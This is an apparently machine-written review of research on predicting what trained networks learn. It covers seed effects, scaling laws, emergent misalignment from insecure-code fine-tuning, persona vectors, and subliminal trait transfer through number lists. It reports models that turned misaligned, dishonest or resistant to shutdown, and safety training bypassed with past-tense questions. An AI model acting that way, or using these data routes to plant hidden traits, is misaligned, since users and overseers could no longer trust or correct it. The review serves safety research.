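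A feature that is stable across dictionaries can still depend on the network's seed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders in Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders are dictionaries trained to imitate a layer of neurons. In most set-ups, more than half of the features that recurred across transcoder seeds were neurons of the model. Even a transcoder with a million features had only 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons that the paper counts in the original layer. If few of Gemma's neurons would recur in another training run, as in GPT-2, many of these stable features would not recur either.

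Testing whether networks learn the same directions requires training them from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Li and co-workers, which found that separately trained networks learned the same low-dimensional spaces but not the same axes within them. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and co-workers found similar spaces of autoencoder features even in different language models. So it seems possible in principle to predict which space a group of features will occupy, relative to the rest of the representation. Predicting a single direction within that space requires something that distinguishes it, such as a pattern in the data that is stronger than the others. In the calculation for the months, the once-a-year sine and cosine are equally strong, so the data determine the plane of the circle but no particular axes within it.

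### Same algorithm, different parts

Networks might also solve a task in the same way but with different components. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Tigges and co-workers followed the circuits of language models through training and across model sizes. The overall mechanisms stayed consistent, although the individual components that carried them out changed. Someone who had inspected a small model could therefore have predicted the algorithm in a larger one, but would have had to search again for the components.

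The toy networks that learned modular addition show the same pattern across seeds. All five of Nanda and colleagues' runs used trigonometry, with different frequencies. But the algorithm itself can change with the network's design, as with the clock and pizza algorithms, and sometimes with the seed alone.

Separate training runs are most likely to learn different features where two solutions are almost equally easy to learn. According to Biderman and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that random variation sorts runs into distinct groups that generalise differently when models are near the threshold of acquiring an ability. Later work has linked such groups to different internal mechanisms.

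An average over runs can be misleading when the runs learn different features. Suppose that in Wang and Murfet's bracket task, 40 of 100 networks learn to check the nesting and score 1, while the other 60 only count the brackets and score 0. A theory could correctly predict the average score of 0.4, even though no network would score 0.4. It would be more useful to predict that each network has a 40 per cent chance of learning to check the nesting.

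How much the seed affects which algorithm a network learns therefore depends on how close the alternative solutions' learning coefficients are. With 10,000 training examples and a difference of 0.5, Wang and Murfet's theory gives odds of 100 to 1 in favour of one solution, so a forecaster could in principle ignore the seed and predict the algorithm from the architecture and data. If the difference is 0.05, the odds are only about 1.6 to 1, and even a perfect theory would be wrong about 39 per cent of the time without the seed.

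### One run of a large model

Nearly all the evidence about seeds comes from small models, because training a large one several times is expensive. The results on model size are also mixed. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agree more about which inputs are similar, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found that a smaller share of neurons recurred across seeds in GPT2-medium than in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this share may fall as models grow, but it was only 1.26 per cent in Pythia 160M, which is much smaller than GPT2-medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

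If both trends continued, the geometry of large models would become easier to predict and their individual neurons would become harder to predict. Researchers could test this without retraining the largest models, by training smaller models of various sizes, with several seeds at each size, and measuring the geometry, directions and neurons in each one.

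## Forecasting behaviour from training data

Developers who can afford only one run of a large model already use scaling laws to forecast its final loss before they start. In 2022, Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind fitted such a law to more than 400 runs and got

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about as much computation to train, and the formula gives it 1.94. The researchers trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it did predict text better than Gopher. A year later, OpenAI reported that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Developers also use such forecasts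 during a run, as Biderman and colleagues point out, because a loss that departs from the predicted curve is an early sign of trouble.

The loss is an average, so a developer can learn very little from it about particular features or behaviour. If a behaviour depends on one token in a million, and a change makes the right token 150 times less likely there, the loss on that token rises by ln 150, or about 5, but the average rises by only 0.000005. Kangaslahti and co-workers, cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that a smooth average curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills. Models with the same loss can also behave differently on new inputs, as Wang and Murfet's bracket networks did.

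### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley and co-workers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a request for help with Python code by supplying code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned (for example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans), while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent for some models. Betley and co-workers called the effect emergent misalignment.

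*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the earlier experiment's controls, which used secure code or examples where the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the context in which the assistant supplies it matters.

Other researchers have found the effect with very different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27 to 35 per cent of the time. Harmless data can also produce it. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless aesthetic or scatological preferences, and classified 5.9 and 4.5 per cent of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned. An earlier study had found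 about the same rate after training on bad code.

### Did anyone expect it?

Betley and co-workers discovered the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, the study's senior researcher, the respondents found the real results very surprising. Most discoveries of this kind have weaker evidence that they were unexpected. However, judging a result on a list is easier than thinking of it, and the respondents did not have to forecast a rate.

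Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, ran a more systematic test. They used automated searches to create 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Fine-tuning a small model on any of them made it more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting being shut down, although many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. Machine-learning researchers then read some of the datasets and chose from the eight behaviours:

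| | Named the behaviour the dataset was built to cause | Named any behaviour it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Researchers | 21 per cent | 63 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 per cent | 86 per cent |

The AI model did much better than the researchers. However, most of the difference between its two scores came from one answer, resisting shutdown, a behaviour that two-thirds of the datasets caused.

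These figures probably overstate how unpredictable ordinary data is, because one of the four search methods rewarded datasets whose effects were hard to predict. But everyone in the study had a list of eight behaviours to choose from, which a developer with a new dataset doesn't have.

The side effects depended mostly on the data rather than the model. About 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, though only 53 per cent of the most surprising ones did. Some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

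### An explanation found afterwards

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for features that could explain the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these datasets caused misalignment, but matching datasets of correct answers did not.

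They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten features stood out. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine represented sarcasm.

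The researchers suggest that a language model learns many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, because this is an easy way to lower the loss, and their other habits appear too. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious assistant is 100 times as likely as a careful one to supply flawed code without comment. After two examples of such code, the odds are 10,000 to 999, or about 10 to 1. If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would stay the same, which fits the educational control.

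The explanation came after the experiment, though someone could have reasoned this way beforehand. The feature probably existed before the fine-tuning, since the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the kind of text GPT-4o was originally trained on. But nobody knew which of the 2.1 million features would matter.

The explanation may also depend on how the developer fine-tunes the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work by Drake and Eberstadt on a model with 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a misaligned persona when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights on the same data. A forecast from the data alone would have been the same for both methods.

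### Persona vectors

Chen and co-workers (2025) developed a way to forecast such changes before fine-tuning. They start with the name and a short description of a trait. For "evil", the description in *Steering at the Source* (2026) begins "actively seeking to harm, manipulate, and cause suffering to humans". From this, a language model writes five pairs of opposite instructions (to show the trait or to avoid it) and a set of questions. The model under study answers each question under both kinds of instruction, and another model discards the answers that don't follow their instruction. The researchers then average the activity in a chosen layer over the remaining answers and subtract:

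v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

This direction is called a persona vector. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), their difference v is (3, 4). This has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is (0.6, 0.8).

To forecast what a dataset will do, they run the model on its questions and compare the activity h for each answer in the dataset with the activity for the answer the model itself would give:

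shift = average of (h for dataset answer − h for own answer) · v/‖v‖.

If the difference averages (0.5, 1), the shift is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and fine-tuning should strengthen the trait. If it averages (0.8, −0.6), the shift is 0, and the trait should change little. Comparing with the model's own answers matters because fine-tuning a model on answers it would give anyway changes it very little.

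Chen and colleagues tested this with evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The change in activity along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the model then showed the trait (r = 0.76 to 0.97). That change can only be measured after fine-tuning, but the shift calculated from the data beforehand also predicted the trait well. They also used this shift to find examples in real chat data that strengthened a trait but that a language model judging the text had not flagged.

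The forecast requires a trained model, because both v and the shift are calculated from that model's activity. It therefore predicts how fine-tuning will change the use of an existing feature, not which features a new network will learn. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from checkpoints and found that they kept changing throughout pretraining, though mostly early on, so a developer might be able to start forecasting from a fairly early checkpoint. Someone also has to name the trait first, so the method can't forecast changes in a trait that nobody has thought of.

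### Other forecasts for fine-tuning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a forecast that doesn't need a vector for each trait. They averaged a model's activity over a candidate dataset, added a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and counted its answers. The datasets were meant to instil a preference without mentioning it. For Qwen3 14B, these are the percentages of answers that named each target:

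| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two forecasts are close, the third is far too low, and the last is in the wrong direction. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which a real forecaster couldn't do. The method takes about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning, but these results are too unreliable for it to replace a trial run.

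A trial run can be combined with a fitted forecast. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and measured how often they gave such answers in that subject and in others. With p for the rate in the training subject and q for the rate in another, they found that

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, with α = −1 and β = 0.8, a rate of 84 per cent in medical advice (one standard deviation above the middle) gives −0.2, or 42 per cent, in the other subject. A rate of 50 per cent gives 16 per cent.

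For each pair of subjects, nearly the same line fitted all five models. A line fitted to four models typically explained 67 per cent of the variation in the fifth for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for sycophantic ones. Changing the learning rate or the penalty on large weights moved models along the line but hardly changed its slope. Training only the last three layers made the slope shallower for unsafe answers, so the behaviour spread less. Researchers can therefore forecast how far a behaviour will spread, but only after fine-tuning the model and measuring the behaviour in the training subject.

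### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-workers described in 2025, is the hardest case for forecasts based on a dataset's content. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

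Reading the lists would not reveal the preference for owls. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that the original study had AI judges examine the data and also gave a model many examples in its prompt, and neither method revealed the trait. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations, such as a model that loves cats producing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights shared by the teacher and student, which should have weakened a signal of this kind, but the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. They conclude that the numbers probably reflect accidental connections in the weights, which only a model with the same connections can decode. Shuffling the numbers within each list destroys the signal.

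Looking inside the model helped only a little. The original model's average activity on the lists contained no trace of the animal. The gradients contained a trace when the researchers had created the teacher by steering, but not when they had used a written instruction. Even with steering, Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably have missed the signal without knowing which directions to check.

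### What the theorem guarantees

Cloud and co-workers also proved that some transfer is to be expected when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Let Δ be a small change in the weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the outputs for some unrelated inputs. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to copy these outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by

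ηJᵀJΔ,

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves towards it whenever that change affects the copied outputs at all.

Suppose that a model has two weights and that its output on an unrelated input is w₁ + 2w₂. The teacher's trait comes from raising w₁ by 0.1, which also raises this output by 0.1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the student changes its weights by 0.1 × 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.01, 0.02). This raises w₁, so the student gains a little of the trait without ever seeing an example of it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* by calculating how training on one output changes another. If the student started from different weights, its slopes would be different and the guarantee would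 no longer hold.

The guarantee covers a single small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on handwritten digits. The network had the usual ten outputs plus three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student, which started from the same weights, learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

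The student then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, on average, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. On 78 per cent of the steps, the gradient for copying the outputs pointed at least slightly in the same direction as the gradient for learning the digits, although the average cosine between them was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of the copying gradient that aligned with the digit gradient, the student copied the outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent, so this small alignment was responsible for the transfer. Across 100 random seeds, the student's accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 per cent, so the theorem predicts that the student will learn something about digits but not how much.

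In language models, the effect depends on many details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks (the rank limits how complex a change the added weights can make) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that preceded the user's message. In one set-up, a student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time with the instruction used in training and 13 per cent of the time without it.

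However, the title of their paper claims too much. The digit experiment didn't use LoRA, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer from steered teachers in language models with all the weights trained. Still, these results make it hard to use the theorem to predict how strong the effect will be. It is easier to predict where there is a risk, by checking whether the model that generated the data and the model being trained share an ancestor.

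### Should researchers study training or finished models?

Biderman and colleagues think the field relies too much on repairing models after training. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model's bias. Safety training can also be superficial. People have bypassed it by asking questions in the past tense, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken it.

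One proposal is to measure progress by three abilities. The first is to predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. Besides the loss, the proposal's best example is memorisation. Researchers hypothesised that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. The first experiments found no such effect, but later ones with better methods did.

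Intervening is harder, because a developer has to recognise during training that something is going wrong and know how to change course. One method, from Chen and co-workers, is to add the persona vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activity during fine-tuning. This made the model less likely to acquire the trait, apparently because it no longer had to change its weights to fit the data. Drake and Eberstadt tried the opposite intervention and got a consistent result, although they had only one run for each condition. When they steered a model away from a misaligned persona during training, its rate of misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent.

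To design training, a developer would first choose the properties and then construct a procedure that reliably produces them. Wang and Murfet's patterning is an early attempt with small networks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried something similar with models of 6.9 billion weights, and found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the original training text cut misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. But design is still difficult, even for simple targets. Biderman and colleagues consider an image generator whose pictures of each profession should show the same share of women as in official statistics. Matching those shares in the training data doesn't work, and no known training method achieves the target.

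The opposing view is that developers are releasing models now and need methods that already work. Results from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI are good evidence for this. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce misalignment in a model trained on insecure code to 0.1 per cent. The toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, and it became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the standard test detected any misalignment. The team did this without being able to predict emergent misalignment from the data.

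But the misalignment was easy to repair partly because the researchers already knew about it and had a test for it. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that made it more dishonest, and the problem was discovered only after the model's release, though the discovery helped Anthropic improve the next version's training. Repairs can also be incomplete. When OpenAI's researchers repaired their model with correct health advice instead of secure code, its misalignment almost disappeared, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with secure code.

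Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term repairs are often necessary and want a science of training to supplement them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where to put effort. Testing and inspection are clearly more useful today for deciding whether to release a particular model, despite the limits of the tools, but they can't help with a decision that has to be made before the model exists.

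### What a developer or regulator could know beforehand

Before training a model from scratch, a developer can forecast its loss and, with less confidence, its scores on some benchmarks. Tests of earlier models give a rough idea of how the new one will behave, but nobody can yet calculate, for example, how often it will deceive users.

Before fine-tuning, a developer can use persona vectors to check whether a dataset is likely to strengthen a known trait. For traits that nobody has named, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes how to use a model's internal features to list the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. The developer can then decide which of these concepts the model should learn. A strong language model can also read the data and suggest what side effects training on it might have.

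The developer can also fine-tune a small model first. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to find datasets that cause side effects, and 82 per cent of those datasets had the same effect on a model with 14 billion weights. This doesn't measure how many side effects occur only in the larger model, because the researchers kept only datasets that had affected the small model.

A regulator who relies on tests of finished models can require them before release, but can learn about a planned training run only from earlier models. With the science that Biderman and colleagues want, the regulator could ask for a forecast of the model's behaviour before training and later compare it with the trained model's behaviour. Simon and colleagues make the related point that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. At present, only the loss can be forecast reliably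 enough for this purpose. A regulator could use that forecast to estimate how capable the model will be, but not to predict whether it will be honest.

In light of subliminal learning, a regulator could ask developers to record which models generated their training data and which original model each of those came from. This requirement could be introduced before there is a better theory.
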